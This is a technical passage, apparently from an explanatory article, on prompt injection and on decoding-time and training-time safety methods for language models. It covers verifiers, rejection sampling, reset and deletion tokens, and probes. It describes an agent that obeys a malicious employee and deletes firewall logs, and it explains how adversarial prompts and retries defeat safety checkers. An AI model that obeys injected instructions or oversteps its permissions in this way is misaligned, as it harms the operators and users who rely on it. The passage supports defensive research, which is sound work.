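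A language model has no equivalent separation. The developer's instructions and the outsider's text reach it as one sequence of tokens, and it predicts the next token from all of them. Developers can mark outside text as data and train a model to give their own instructions priority, which makes attacks less likely to succeed. David C still thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection, and advises organisations not to use a language model where they can't tolerate the remaining risk. According to The Decoder, OpenAI has also said that the problem may never be fully solved. These are expert judgements, not proofs. The low rates for Opus 5 don't contradict them, because David C expects developers to make attacks rarer.

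Ordinary software fails too. A rule in code protects a system only if the code is correct and programmers use it. Researchers described SQL injection in the 1990s, but attacks didn't peak until around 2010, and safer defaults made them rare only after a decade of break-ins. David C fears that companies will repeat this pattern as they add language models to most of their applications.

### Rules enforced outside the model

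Developers can still get guarantees by placing ordinary code between a model and whatever it can affect. The code checks each output or requested action against a fixed rule, so the guarantee holds whichever tokens the model samples.

| Rule in code | What holds on every run | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The output must be "approve" or "reject" | The output is one of these two words | Whether it is the right one |
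| The agent can't write to log files | The agent never changes the logs | What it does to other files |
| Payments can't exceed $100 a day in total | The daily loss is at most $100 | Who receives the money |
| Email goes only to listed addresses | No one else receives a message | What the messages say |

A developer can enforce an output format during decoding by removing every token that would break it, just as truncation removes improbable tokens. A safe format must still allow the model to decline, because excluding refusals can make compliance more likely. In the earlier example at temperature 1, removing the refusal from the permitted tokens raises the probability of the compliant opening from 4.7% to 73%.

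Permissions matter most for agents, which can act on other systems. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from four other countries, describes an agent that installs software updates and has write access to all files. A malicious employee asks it to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs. More testing might have revealed that the agent sometimes obeys such requests, but removing its write access to the logs would have made the deletion impossible.

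The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies note that an agent may act differently on identical prompts because of random sampling, differences in context or changes in its surroundings. They say that controls on inputs can only partly reduce many common risks, and that gaps in current evaluation methods make reliable validation of agent security "nearly impossible". They recommend drawing several responses to the same prompt during evaluation, but rely mainly on limits that agents can't override. They say code should check permissions at every request, since an attacker can exploit an approval granted at start-up and never rechecked. System designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need a person's approval. For now, the agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

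David C relays the rule that when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's level. An agent reading a stranger's email would then have no access to tools the stranger couldn't use. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, Microsoft has developed FIDES, which prevents indirect prompt injection deterministically through information flow control. This technique tracks where data came from and restricts what a program may do with it. Such a system can block a forbidden action even when an injected instruction has misled the model, but it can't ensure that the model chooses well among the permitted actions.

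The meaning of free text is much harder to control. A program can check an email address against a list and get the right result every time, but a message can reveal a secret in countless ways. Checking for that requires a judge, which also makes mistakes. If a model writes a harmful message once in 1,000 answers and the judge independently catches 99% of those messages, on average one harmful answer still gets through in every 100,000. The judge greatly reduces the failure rate but doesn't eliminate it, and testers would need about 300,000 trials without a failure to confirm the lower rate directly.

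## Generating text with a checker that can erase tokens

When a checker flags an answer as harmful, the surrounding system can block the answer, or it can delete the flagged text and have the model sample again. Deleting and resampling provides the rollback that the generation loop lacks. The result depends on how much text the system deletes at a time and how often the checker is wrong.

### Rejecting whole answers

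The simplest method, rejection sampling, generates a complete answer, checks it, and starts over if it fails. If a share $a$ of the model's answers pass, finding one takes $1/a$ drafts on average. Let $A$ be the set of answers that pass. Each answer $y$ in $A$ comes out with probability

$$\frac{p(y \mid x)}{\sum_{u \in A} p(u \mid x)}$$

Truncation rescales the probabilities of single tokens in the same way. Acceptable answers therefore keep their odds relative to one another.

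The method needs many drafts when few of them pass. In *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) asked a small open model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, for 32 tokens of text without the letter "e". Only 6 of 10,000 drafts passed, so one usable text takes about 1,700 drafts on average.

Repeated drafts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a share $h$ of drafts are harmful, and the judge misses a share $m$ of those but never rejects a harmless draft. The harmful share of the answers that pass is then

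$$\frac{hm}{hm + (1-h)}$$

With $h$ at 4.7% and $m$ at 1%, about one accepted answer in 2,000 is harmful. But if an attacker finds a prompt that makes 99% of drafts harmful, half of the accepted answers are harmful, because the system keeps drawing drafts until the checker accepts one. If the system allowed only one draft before returning a fixed refusal, the attacker would get a harmful answer 1% of the time, or nearly 5% with five drafts. An operator who uses rejection sampling for safety therefore needs to limit retries and return a refusal when the limit is reached.

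### Checking every token

A process verifier saves work by checking unfinished answers. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines an ideal process verifier as one that accepts a prefix exactly when at least one continuation would make an acceptable answer. The system draws one token and consults the verifier. If the verifier rejects the token, the system draws another for the same position.

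A process verifier can greatly reduce the number of calls to the model. Suppose the only acceptable answer is a string of $D$ zeros, and the model writes 0 or 1 with equal probability. Each complete draft takes $D$ calls and has a $1/2^D$ chance of being correct, so rejection sampling needs $D \cdot 2^D$ calls on average. With a process verifier, each position takes two tries on average, so the whole string takes $2D$ calls. For 20 bits, that is 40 calls instead of about 21 million.

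Botta and colleagues also prove that some tasks are infeasible without a process verifier, even when a finished answer is easy to check. In their first example, a model writes $D-1$ random bits and then a last bit that makes the number of ones odd. After one hidden sequence, it makes the number even instead. The task is to find a string with an even number of ones that the model can write. The model's behaviour on other sequences reveals nothing about the hidden one, so any method needs on the order of $2^{D-1}$ calls to the model, or about a trillion for 41 bits. They consider this a realistic obstacle because language models often behave unpredictably in long, unlikely texts. A verifier would help here only if it could identify which continuations the model can produce.

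The second example is a version of the knapsack problem, in which the task is to select numbers from a list that add up to a given total. Checking a selection is quick, but the problem is NP-hard, so no one knows an efficient method that always finds a solution. A perfect process verifier would make the task easy, but the verifier would then have to do the hard part, which is determining whether a partial selection can still reach the total.

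### How a token filter changes the odds

Token-by-token checking can also distort the probabilities of valid answers. Suppose the model writes three random bits and the answer must contain at least one zero. Seven of the eight strings qualify, and rejection sampling returns each with probability 1/7. A process verifier accepts any first two bits, because the third can still be a zero. It intervenes only after the prefix 11, when it forces the third bit to be zero. The string 110 therefore gets the full probability of that prefix, which is 1/4, while the other six valid strings get 1/8 each.

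The distortion arises because the verifier reports only whether a good ending is possible. To restore the right odds, it has to report how likely one is. Let $V(x, y_{1:h})$ be the probability that the model, continuing at random from the first $h$ tokens, ends with an acceptable answer. The system should then choose each token $v$ with probability proportional to

$$p(v \mid x, y_{1:h})\, V(x, y_{1:h}, v)$$

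In the example, $V$ is 1 after a first bit of 0 and 3/4 after a first bit of 1, so the system picks 1 with probability 3/7 instead of 1/2. After that 1, it picks another 1 with probability 1/3. The string 110 then has probability 3/7 × 1/3 = 1/7, which is the correct value.

Filters on real text show the same effect. When Rohatgi and colleagues blocked every token containing an "e", one output was about someone who wanted to buy "two hamburgars". Once the model had started the word, the filter blocked its normal ending, so the model misspelled it.

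In the running example of a harmful request, "Sure" opens 4.7% of all answers but only 1% of the harmless ones. Rejection sampling with a perfect judge would therefore leave "Sure" at the start of 1% of answers. A filter that blocks only text with no harmless continuation always lets "Sure" through, because the model could still decline afterwards. With this filter, 4.7% of answers still start with "Sure", and the filter has to prevent harm later in each of them.

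Checking whole sentences does not remove the distortion. In *C-SafeGen*, Kang, Chen and Li (2026) describe a system in which a guard model, a classifier trained to spot unsafe text, judges each claim as the model completes it. If the guard flags a claim, the system erases it and draws another. They state a theorem that, without an extra resampling step, this method gives the same distribution as rejecting whole answers. A simple case contradicts the theorem. Suppose a model opens with claim A or claim B, each half the time, and both are safe. After A the second claim is always safe, but after B it is safe only 10% of the time. If the system rejects whole answers, 91% of the accepted answers open with A, compared with 50% if it redraws only the flagged claim.

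### Erasing several tokens at once

When a verifier rejects a token, the real fault may lie earlier, in a prefix from which the model is likely to go wrong. Botta and colleagues therefore let the system erase several tokens:

1. Draw a token and add it to the answer.
2. Have the verifier check the extended answer.
3. If the verifier rejects it and the system has not used up its quota of $Q$ erasures, delete the last $B$ tokens.
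4. Refill those $B$ positions with the most probable tokens, then return to the first step.

The refill uses greedy decoding because unusual prefixes lead the model into mistakes, and probable tokens bring it back to more familiar text.

The main test used a small model that Botta and colleagues trained to write balanced brackets, where "[()]" is correct and "([)]" is not. The training text contained mostly round brackets, and the test prompts contained many square ones. The researchers collected prefixes after which the model had generated a wrong token. When it continued from these prefixes with top-p sampling at 0.9, it completed 33% correctly. Erasing one token first raised this only to 37%, but erasing four raised it to 59% and erasing eight to 79%. The mistakes therefore depended heavily on the tokens before them.

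In that comparison, the researchers chose where to erase. They then trained a simple verifier on the model's internal activity to make that choice. With up to four erasures of six tokens each, accuracy on the same kind of prefix reached 92%. The gains were smaller on 10,000 new prompts that they had not selected for failure. With up to four erasures of four tokens each, errors fell from 462 to 200 without truncation and from 240 to 179 with top-p at 0.9.

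Botta and colleagues examined 225 of the remaining mistakes and found that the system had used up its quota in every case. Once the quota is used up, the algorithm lets the model finish without intervening. This is reasonable for brackets, but a safety system would have to refuse at that point.

The evidence from code is weaker. Botta and colleagues asked CodeLlama, an open model with 7 billion parameters, to write tests for a short Python function. With the best ordinary sampling settings, 66.0% of the requested tests were correct and distinct. Backtracking raised this to 71.4%, but the standard error of the first figure is 4.2 points, so chance could explain the difference. Replacing the trained verifier with a perfect rule-based one raised the backtracking figure only to 71.9%. Erasing ten tokens at a time instead of four lowered it to 62.2%. Botta and colleagues suspect that needless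 erasures give an imperfect model more opportunities to make mistakes.

Programming tools can also serve as the checker. *Verifiers in the Loop* (2026) translates programs from one language to another and calls compilers, type checkers and tests while the model is writing. It runs these checks at the end of a statement, block or function because a half-written line usually can't be tested. *AGDecode* (2026), which enforces safety rules in generated code, provisionally accepts tokens when a check takes too long and erases them if a later check fails.

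### A random walk that can step back

Botta and colleagues assume a perfect verifier in their proofs. Rohatgi and colleagues ask what happens when the scores $\hat V$ are only estimates of $V$. Their example uses an alphabet of three equally likely letters, a, b and c, and accepts any answer without a c. A fair sampler would use a and b equally often. The verifier is nearly right but overrates every unfinished answer that ends in a by a factor of $1+\epsilon$. Token-by-token sampling then picks a with probability

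$$\frac{1+\epsilon}{2+\epsilon}$$

If $\epsilon$ is 10%, this is 52.4%, so the average number of a's in a 100-letter answer rises from 50 to 52.4. That is hard to notice because the standard deviation is 5. In a 10,000-letter answer, the average rises from 5,000 to 5,238 and the standard deviation is 50, so most answers contain more a's than a fair sampler would be likely to produce even once in many thousands of answers. The excess grows in proportion to the length $H$ and the standard deviation in proportion to $\sqrt H$, so the detectable error grows roughly as $\epsilon\sqrt H$ until it reaches its maximum. Every answer here is still acceptable, unlike in LeCun's formula $(1-e)^n$, and only the proportions are wrong.

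The method that Rohatgi and colleagues propose, VGB, treats generation as a random walk on a tree. The root is the empty answer, each branch adds one token, and the tips are finished answers. From an unfinished answer $y_{1:h}$, the walk can add a token or erase the last one, with probabilities proportional to these weights:

$$\text{add } v:\; p(v \mid x, y_{1:h})\,\hat V(x, y_{1:h}, v) \qquad\quad \text{erase:}\; \hat V(x, y_{1:h})$$

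If the scores were perfect, the weights for adding a token would sum to the weight for erasing one, so the walk would erase half the time. In the three-letter example, with $\epsilon$ at 10%, it erases a final *a* 51.2% of the time and a final *b* 48.8% of the time. The inflated score makes the walk both add and erase *a* too often, and these errors offset each other.

The cancellation is exact for finished answers. Each link between a partial answer and its one-token extension $y_{1:h}$ has the same weight in both directions, $p(y_{1:h} \mid x)\,\hat V(x, y_{1:h})$. In the long run, such a walk visits each point in proportion to the total weight of its links. A finished answer has only one link, so its frequency is proportional to the model's probability for that answer multiplied by its score. If the scores of finished answers are right, errors in earlier scores do not affect the relative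 frequencies of those answers. VGB generalizes a random walk that Alistair Sinclair and Mark Jerrum published in 1989 for sampling solutions to counting problems.

The errors do affect how long the walk takes. The main theorem assumes an exact check of finished answers and scores for unfinished ones that are always within a fixed factor of the truth:

$$\frac{1}{1+\epsilon} \le \frac{\hat V(x, y_{1:h})}{V(x, y_{1:h})} \le 1+\epsilon$$

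Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, the walk then needs about $H^2(1+\epsilon)^4$ steps to come close to the right distribution. It may stop at an unfinished answer, and rerunning it until it stops at a finished one raises the total to about $H^3$. A known modification reduces this to about $H^2$. For an answer of 1,000 tokens, $H^2$ is a million steps, while ordinary generation takes 1,000.

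The condition on the scores requires the verifier to give exactly zero to every prefix that has no acceptable completion and a positive score to every other prefix. If it scores even one unusual but harmless prefix at a thousandth of its true value, $1+\epsilon$ is 1,000 and the guaranteed number of steps rises by a factor of a trillion.

Rohatgi and colleagues also prove a result for scores that are accurate only on average over the answers the system should produce, without an exact final check. The number of steps then grows as $H^5$, and the guarantee is weaker. It ensures that most typical acceptable answers get a probability that isn't far below the right one, but it doesn't rule out unacceptable answers. Some conditions that seem natural are too weak for any efficient method to work. For example, a verifier can have a small average error on the model's ordinary answers, and so do well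 in tests on typical output, but still give no useful guidance on the rare answers that the system needs.

Rohatgi and colleagues ran their experiments with a simplified version of VGB that stops at the first finished answer. The proof does not cover this version. The table shows their results for completing one difficult bracket prompt 3,000 times with each method, using a trained verifier. A step is one token drafted or one move of the walk.

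| Method | Correct | Distinct correct answers | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 2.8% | 43 | 17 |
| Token-by-token sampling with scores | 58.0% | 132 | 17 |
| Best-scoring of 8 candidates for each token | 97.5% | 18 | 136 |
| VGB | 93.2% | 137 | 393 |
| VGB with momentum | 96.4% | 120 | 78 |

VGB was much more accurate than token-by-token sampling, but picking the best of eight candidates was even more accurate and took a third of the steps. VGB's outputs were more varied than that method's. The momentum version of VGB saves steps by making the walk less likely to reverse direction, but in another test it matched the correct distribution less closely than plain VGB.

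Rejection sampling was also competitive with VGB. The two were compared on 12 prompts that the model alone completed correctly 1% to 10% of the time. VGB took fewer steps on 10 of them, but its largest saving was from 981 steps to 441. The much larger savings predicted by the theory appear only when acceptable answers are far rarer.

When Qwen2.5-0.5B wrote Python tests, VGB matched the correct distribution of lengths better than token-by-token sampling but did no better on the types of data or the number of distinct answers. *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026) later showed that VGB is a special case of a broader class of random processes with rewinding, and *Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets* (2026) adapted VGB to continuous data. In that paper's tests, verifier errors slowed the adapted method without changing its final distribution, while several competing methods still produced outputs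 in the wrong proportions.

### Checkers for harmful text

A computer can check brackets against an exact rule and test code by running it, but a safety verifier has to judge meaning, often before the dangerous part has appeared. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) distinguishes two verifier errors in reasoning tasks. Rejecting a sound step can lead to a needless "I don't know", while accepting a faulty one can lead to a wrong answer. In a safety system, the first error can lead to a needless refusal and the second to a harmful answer.

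The ideal process verifier of Botta and colleagues would do little to prevent harm. Almost any opening can still lead to a harmless answer, so the verifier would accept nearly everything until the harmful text appeared. A safety system needs to estimate how likely harm is. That likelihood depends on the model and its sampling settings, so a verifier trained on one model may be wrong about another.

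In *CARE*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested backtracking on safety directly, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the public BeaverTails prompts. Their system hides the latest 40 tokens from the user, and a guard model checks the text after every 20 new ones. If the guard model flags the text, the system erases the hidden tokens and has the model write a short self-criticism that begins "...oh I'm sorry, I just realized" before continuing. The system tries this up to five times.

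The share of harmful answers fell from 12.28% to 4.53%. Hu and colleagues compared this with contrastive decoding, which lowers the probability of tokens that an unsafe version of the model favours. Using it on every token left 6.55% of answers harmful and made the answers almost useless. When it was used only after a rollback, 4.57% were harmful, and a judge model rated the answers better than GPT-4o's about half the time. Most of the benefit for ordinary users therefore came from intervening only when the guard flagged a problem.

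These figures are weaker evidence of reduced harm than they appear, because the same classifier appears to have both triggered the rollbacks and graded the results. Both the 12.28% and the 4.53% would then omit harmful text that the classifier can't recognise. Each rollback is also limited to 40 tokens, so if a harmful answer began 200 tokens earlier, its opening stays in place and continues to influence what the model writes. The self-criticism may help because it changes the text that the model continues from, whereas redrawing only the last 40 tokens would have the model continue from the same text as before.

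Kang and colleagues also calculate an upper bound on their system's risk. If the measured risk is zero, this is the zero-failure bound described earlier. But they define risk as one minus the probability that the guard model assigns to "safe". The bound therefore limits how often the guard would flag the output, and doesn't cover harm that the guard misses.

Relying more heavily on a verifier can magnify the effect of its errors. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* considers systems that multiply each answer's probability by its verifier score raised to a power $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is 10, an answer that the verifier overrates by 10% gets $1.1^{10}$, or about 2.6 times, its proper weight. The paper recommends setting $\alpha$ according to how much the operator trusts the verifier rather than always making it large.

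### Models that do not write from left to right

Diffusion language models fill in blank positions (masks) in any order, often several at once, and can use the words on both sides of a gap. In principle, a system could also turn any word back into a blank. But according to *Don't Settle Too Early* (2025), most existing diffusion language models keep a token fixed once they have filled it in. These models therefore lack rollback, just as ordinary language models do.

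Filling several positions at once also introduces a new kind of error. *BackPlay* (2026) explains that each token may be plausible by itself and still not fit the others. Suppose a model assigns equal probability to "New York" and "Los Angeles" in two blank positions. If it fills both at once, neither choice depends on the other, and it writes "New Angeles" or "Los York" half the time. *Remask, Don't Replace* (Yao, 2026) points out that if such a mismatch is kept, it becomes context for later predictions and has much the same effect as a bad prefix in an ordinary model.

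Researchers have proposed several ways to revise these tokens. *Targeted Remasking* (2026) describes ReMDM, an early method that masks tokens again at random, and CORE, which looks for tokens that are too sensitive to changes in the surrounding text. Another method, PRISM, adds a small component that estimates how likely each token is to be correct in its context. *NAVIRA* (2026) explains that this component learns from partly filled texts, where each predicted token is labeled according to whether it matches the original. *Don't Settle Too Early* trains the model itself to turn its incorrect tokens back into masks.

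Yao's method needs no further training. It masks a token again if the model assigns it a low probability given the current text, and later steps fill the gap. When Yao used this rule to select tokens, masking them gave better results than replacing them immediately. One possible reason is that a replacement immediately becomes context for other tokens, whereas a masked token can be filled in after more of the text is in place.

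These methods look for tokens that fit badly, but the words of a fluent harmful answer fit together well, so a consistency check gives no grounds for removing them. If a model began to refuse in the middle of such an answer, the check could even flag the refusal as out of place. A diffusion model would need a separate safety verifier to decide what to erase, and that verifier would face the same difficulties as one for an ordinary model.

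Evidence on the safety of these models is mixed. They too show a form of shallow safety alignment. *Safer by Diffusion, Broken by Context* (2026) describes a safety advantage of diffusion models and a way it fails. It also cites 2025 studies in which carefully designed prompts got past these models' safety training.

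## Training models to take back harmful text

Operators who use an external checker have to run a second program and keep it suited to the model it checks, so researchers have also trained models to flag and withdraw their own harmful text. In most of these methods the model still only adds tokens, but some of those tokens are commands for the surrounding software to delete text.

### Where the withdrawn text goes

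A model that has written something harmful can add a correction, discard the whole answer or delete only the harmful passage. Deleting text from the user's copy does not necessarily remove it from the model's context.

| Correction | What the user receives | What the model continues from |
|---|---|---|
| Added text | The harmful text and the correction | Both |
| Hidden reasoning | Only the final answer | All the reasoning, including rejected steps |
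| Discarding the whole answer | Only the new answer | The discarded answer and a reset command |
| Deleting a passage from the output | The answer without the passage | The whole text, including the passage |
| Erasing a passage from the context | The answer without the passage | Only the text before the passage |

A reasoning model may draft a harmful plan, reject it and give the user only a refusal. If the service hides the reasoning, the user never sees the plan. But the model rejects the plan by adding text after it, so the plan stays in the context while the model writes its final answer.

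The odds on a second attempt depend on what stays in the context. In the harmful-request example, if software erases a compliant opening, the model draws from the same distribution again and has the same 4.7% chance of complying. If the opening stays and is followed by a command that marks a fresh start, the model draws from a different distribution, which training can push strongly towards refusal.

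### Discarding the whole answer

Earlier researchers had given models a backspace token that removes one token, or an action that removes a sentence of mathematical reasoning. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (2024), Zhang, Chi and colleagues applied this idea to safety by teaching two small open models, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B, to write a reset token. When the token appears, the software discards everything before it, and the user receives only what follows.

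The training had two stages. In the first, the researchers used prompts that each had a safe and an unsafe answer. They cut off the unsafe answer at a random point where Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier, already judged the text so far unsafe. They trained the model to continue from there with the reset token and the safe answer. This stage did not train the model to write the unsafe opening.

The second stage used direct preference optimization with two kinds of answer pairs. In the first kind, the preferred answer was an unsafe opening followed by a reset and a safe answer, and the rejected answer was the complete unsafe answer. In the second kind, the preferred answer was safe, and the rejected answer began safely, reset and then turned unsafe. Llama reset in 0.2% of its answers to harmful test prompts after the first stage and in 49.9% after the second.

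Zhang and colleagues used 1,033 harmful prompts to compare these models with versions trained on the same data without resets. The table gives the share of unsafe answers and, in the last row, the share of prompts with at least one unsafe answer in ten samples at temperature 1.

| Test | Llama, no reset | Llama, reset | Gemma, no reset | Gemma, reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 5.2% | 1.5% | 10.8% | 6.1% |
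| One sample, temperature 1 | 14.4% | 2.8% | 25.2% | 7.6% |
| Worst of 10 | 66% | 16% | over 80% | 39% |

Sampling made the ordinary models much less safe but changed the reset models only slightly. A single sample from a reset model was safer than the better of two samples from an ordinary one. Even so, when each prompt was given to the reset version of Llama ten times, about one prompt in six got at least one unsafe answer, which Zhang and colleagues consider far from what users expect. Llama Guard 2 selected the training examples and graded the results, so the figures may omit kinds of harm that it can't detect.

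On these harmful prompts, users waited about a second longer on average for the first useful token, and the server produced about 12% fewer useful tokens per second. Lowering the reset token's logit by 5 removed most of this slowdown with little loss of safety. On ordinary requests the models almost never reset.

Many resets were unnecessary. In one example, Llama refused to write a tutorial on spreading fake news, reset, and refused again in different words. This may be partly because, in every training pair that discouraged a reset, the answer after the reset was unsafe. A model could therefore learn to avoid the unsafe answer without learning to avoid the reset. Zhang and colleagues mention pairs that would penalise a reset between two safe answers but did not try them.

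Resets may not account for the whole improvement. When the researchers lowered the reset token's logit by 20, which cuts its odds by a factor of almost 500 million, Llama's rate of unsafe answers only doubled. That would make it about 3%, still below the ordinary version's 5.2%, so the training probably also made the model's first drafts safer.

### Deleting only the harmful passage

If a model writes pages of good code and then one offensive comment, a reset discards the code along with the comment. *BSAFE* (Sel, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained models to replace only the harmful passage. The model writes a token that marks a violation, repeats the passage word for word so that the software can find it, writes a second token and then gives the replacement. Each safety policy has its own tokens, so an operator can make corrections under one policy rarer or switch them off, for instance for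 a medical researcher who needs answers that a general product would withhold.

The test used 100 answers that began harmlessly and then broke off early in a harmful passage. Gemma 2 9B went on to write harmful text in 52% of cases with ordinary training, 45% with a resetting method and 9% with BSAFE. The paper credits the resetting method to the work on shallow safety alignment, so the 45% may not reflect how well Zhang and colleagues' reset token would do. Scores on two mathematics tests changed by at most half a point.

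Training on BSAFE's data had a side effect that did not show up in mathematics scores. In *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*, Sel, Keshava and colleagues (2026) compared a model trained on this data with an ordinary one on general chat requests. A judge model preferred the BSAFE-trained model's answers only 28.2% of the time. They attribute this to the training examples, which another model had written and which were often generic.

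Their new method, RLBF, starts from good answers by the model itself and inserts harmful passages into them. The correct place to return to and a good continuation are then already known, and the judge preferred the trained model's answers 49.4% of the time. RLBF also shortens the correction:

1. The model writes a token that names the kind of violation.
2. It writes a second token that gives the number of tokens to delete.
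3. The software removes that many tokens from the user's copy, which requires holding back a small amount of text before displaying it.
4. The model continues from the full text, with the deleted passage still in its context.

The model no longer repeats the harmful passage, so each correction takes about 73 fewer tokens than with BSAFE, which saves roughly three seconds on a typical hosted model.

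After this training on prepared examples, the model practises on its own answers through reinforcement learning. A second model, the critic, looks for violations and determines the reward:

| What the model did | Reward |
|---|---|
| Wrote a safe answer without deleting anything | +1 |
| Deleted a harmful passage and continued safely and usefully | +1 |
| Deleted a harmful passage but continued badly | −0.2 |
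| Deleted a harmless passage | −0.5 |
| Left a harmful passage in place | −1 |

These numbers determine how suspicious a model should be before it deletes something. Let $q$ be the probability that the critic would call a passage harmful, and suppose that the rest of the answer is safe and every correction succeeds. Deleting the passage earns more on average than leaving it if

$$q - 0.5(1-q) > -q + (1-q) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad q > \tfrac{3}{7} \approx 43\%$$

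A model that maximised this reward would leave in place a passage with a 40% chance of being harmful. If the penalty for leaving harm in place were 10 points instead of 1, the threshold for deletion would fall to 12%, but the model would make more needless deletions.

Ordinary models gave harmful answers to 24% to 28% of the harmful requests from a collection of real chats. This fell to 14% to 17% after training on the prepared examples and to 1% to 2% after reinforcement learning. When a harmful passage had already been inserted in the middle of an answer, models failed 3% to 7% of the time both before and after reinforcement learning, which brought no clear further gain. Scores on four general tests barely changed. Training took about 800 GPU-hours per model.

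Sel and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning also teaches the model to avoid writing harmful text in the first place. The reward gives little reason to expect this, since a harmful passage followed by a good correction gets the same reward as an answer that was safe throughout. When they blocked the deletion tokens in one test, the failure rate rose from 1% to 18%, close to the 22% for a model trained with reinforcement learning but without backtracking. Most of the gain therefore came from withdrawing harmful text. Blocking deletion only in the middle of answers raised the rate to 7%.

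### Asking for a fresh judgement in mid-answer

*Any-Depth Alignment*, the 2025 paper that measured how refusals become less common as a harmful opening gets longer, also proposes a remedy that leaves the model's weights unchanged, which is to insert the assistant header again in the middle of an answer. This header is a short marker that chat software puts before each of the model's answers. In safety training, refusals mostly come directly after the header, so repeating it can prompt the model to refuse partway through an answer.

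At regular intervals, for example every 100 tokens, the software copies the unfinished answer, adds the header to the copy and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens there. If these tokens contain a refusal, the software stops the original answer and returns the refusal. Otherwise, it discards the copy and the model continues the original answer.

A faster version adds the header and, instead of generating trial text, applies a linear probe (a simple classifier) to the model's internal activity at that point. The researchers trained the probe on 20,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful conversations. In every model they tested, probes separated harmful from harmless text more accurately at the inserted header than at the latest ordinary token.

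After 500 harmful tokens, Gemma-2-9B almost never refused on its own. The trial-text version refused in 79% to 94% of cases, depending on the test set, and the probe stopped at least 99.7%. With the trial-text version, Claude Sonnet 4 refused in over 95% of cases. The trial-text version worked less well on a DeepSeek model with weaker safety training, but the probe still caught nearly all cases.

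False alarms were rare on harmless prompts chosen to look suspicious: 6.2% for the trial-text version and 0.4% for the probe. The method can only stop answers, so it doesn't fix the model's own needless refusals, which occurred on 14% of the same prompts. Each probe takes about 25 milliseconds regardless of the answer's length, while a separate guard model took nearly 500 milliseconds to read a 10,000-token answer.

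This method ends the whole response after one offensive sentence, whereas BSAFE and RLBF repair the answer. Any harmful text written since the previous check may already have reached the user. The probe also needs access to the model's internal activity, so outsiders could at most use the trial-text version on a model available only through a company's interface.

### Practice at recovering from a bad start

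Recovery training teaches a model to correct itself by adding text, using example answers that begin harmfully and then refuse. Later fine-tuning can undo much of this effect. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, a version of Gemma-2-9B with this training refused about 90% of the time when it was 100 harmful tokens into an answer. After 50 steps of ordinary fine-tuning on harmless instructions, that rate fell to about 10%.

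*Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* describes RECAP, a method that trains reasoning models on their own attempts to recover from flawed reasoning rather than on fixed examples. About half the safety-related training prompts come with flawed reasoning already inserted. Harmful requests are paired with reasoning from a less safe model that leans towards complying, and harmless ones with reasoning from an overcautious model that leans towards refusing. The model has to continue from the inserted reasoning, but its reward depends only on the final answer, so it scores well only if it abandons that reasoning.

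The baseline was an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model trained with the same reinforcement learning but without flawed reasoning. When the test inserted unsafe reasoning, RECAP raised the share of safe answers from 79.2% to 98.7%. Without inserted reasoning, the share rose from 96.8% to 99.7%. Helpful answers to harmless but suspicious-looking prompts increased from 78.0% to 91.9%, so the model did not become safer by refusing everything. A 14-billion-parameter model already answered 96.8% of those prompts helpfully, and RECAP did not change that figure. Mathematics scores did not fall, and the total length of answers stayed about the same.

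The method works only within limits. The model was less safe when every harmful training prompt came with flawed reasoning than when an intermediate share did, because it got no practice at starting safely by itself. Inserting 700 words of flawed reasoning worked less well than inserting 500. Inserting good reasoning was worse than inserting none, since the model could earn the reward just by carrying on.

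A reward based only on the final answer does not require the reasoning to be safe. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses the same kind of flawed beginnings but adds a reward for the reasoning to keep it consistent with the answer.

The flawed reasoning in RECAP also comes from other models, whose mistakes may differ from those of the model being trained. *Self-ReSET* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead collects the model's own mistakes. During training, a guard model labels the model's reasoning token by token. If it labels two consecutive tokens unsafe, the program stores the reasoning up to and including the first unsafe token. The model later continues from these stored beginnings and earns a reward if it reaches a safe answer. The program drops the oldest entries as new ones arrive, so the stored mistakes change as the model's mistakes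 do.

On prompts designed to get past refusals, Qwen3-8B answered safely 95.1% of the time after this training, compared with 80.2% after RECAP and 82.8% after plain reinforcement learning. For a DeepSeek model based on Llama, the lead over RECAP was only 1.6 points. Qwen3-8B answered 96.4% of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts after the training, down from 98.8% before.

### Erasing uncertain reasoning steps

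*Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026) uses rollback in the strict sense, but for mathematics rather than safety. During reinforcement learning, its method, E³RL, divides the model's reasoning into segments of, for example, 1,024 tokens. It scores the model's uncertainty in each segment by combining the average entropy of the next-token distributions with the size of the jumps and peaks in that entropy. If the score exceeds a threshold, the program erases the segment from the context and the model writes a new one from the same prefix.

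The threshold depends on how uncertain the model's other attempts at the same problem were, and it rises with each erasure. After at most five erasures, the program accepts the next segment whatever its score, which prevents endless retries on hard problems.

On the 2026 AIME mathematics contest, Qwen3-8B trained with erasure had a slightly higher average score than with competing training methods, but it did not solve more of the problems. It averaged 51.3% correct over 32 attempts per problem, compared with 50.8% for the best competing method. It solved 73.3% of the problems at least once in those attempts, while two competing methods reached 76.7%. On the 2025 contest, its lead in average score was larger, at 44.8% to 41.4%.

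Raising the limit on erasures from one to five increased the score on the 2026 contest from 48.4% to 51.3%. Segments of 512 tokens gave the best result, 52.5%, while segments of 256 tokens broke up coherent reasoning and segments of 4,096 tokens delayed the check too long. Wang and colleagues argue that the gains come from where the extra sampling happens, not just how much there is, but they don't compare methods using equal amounts of computation.

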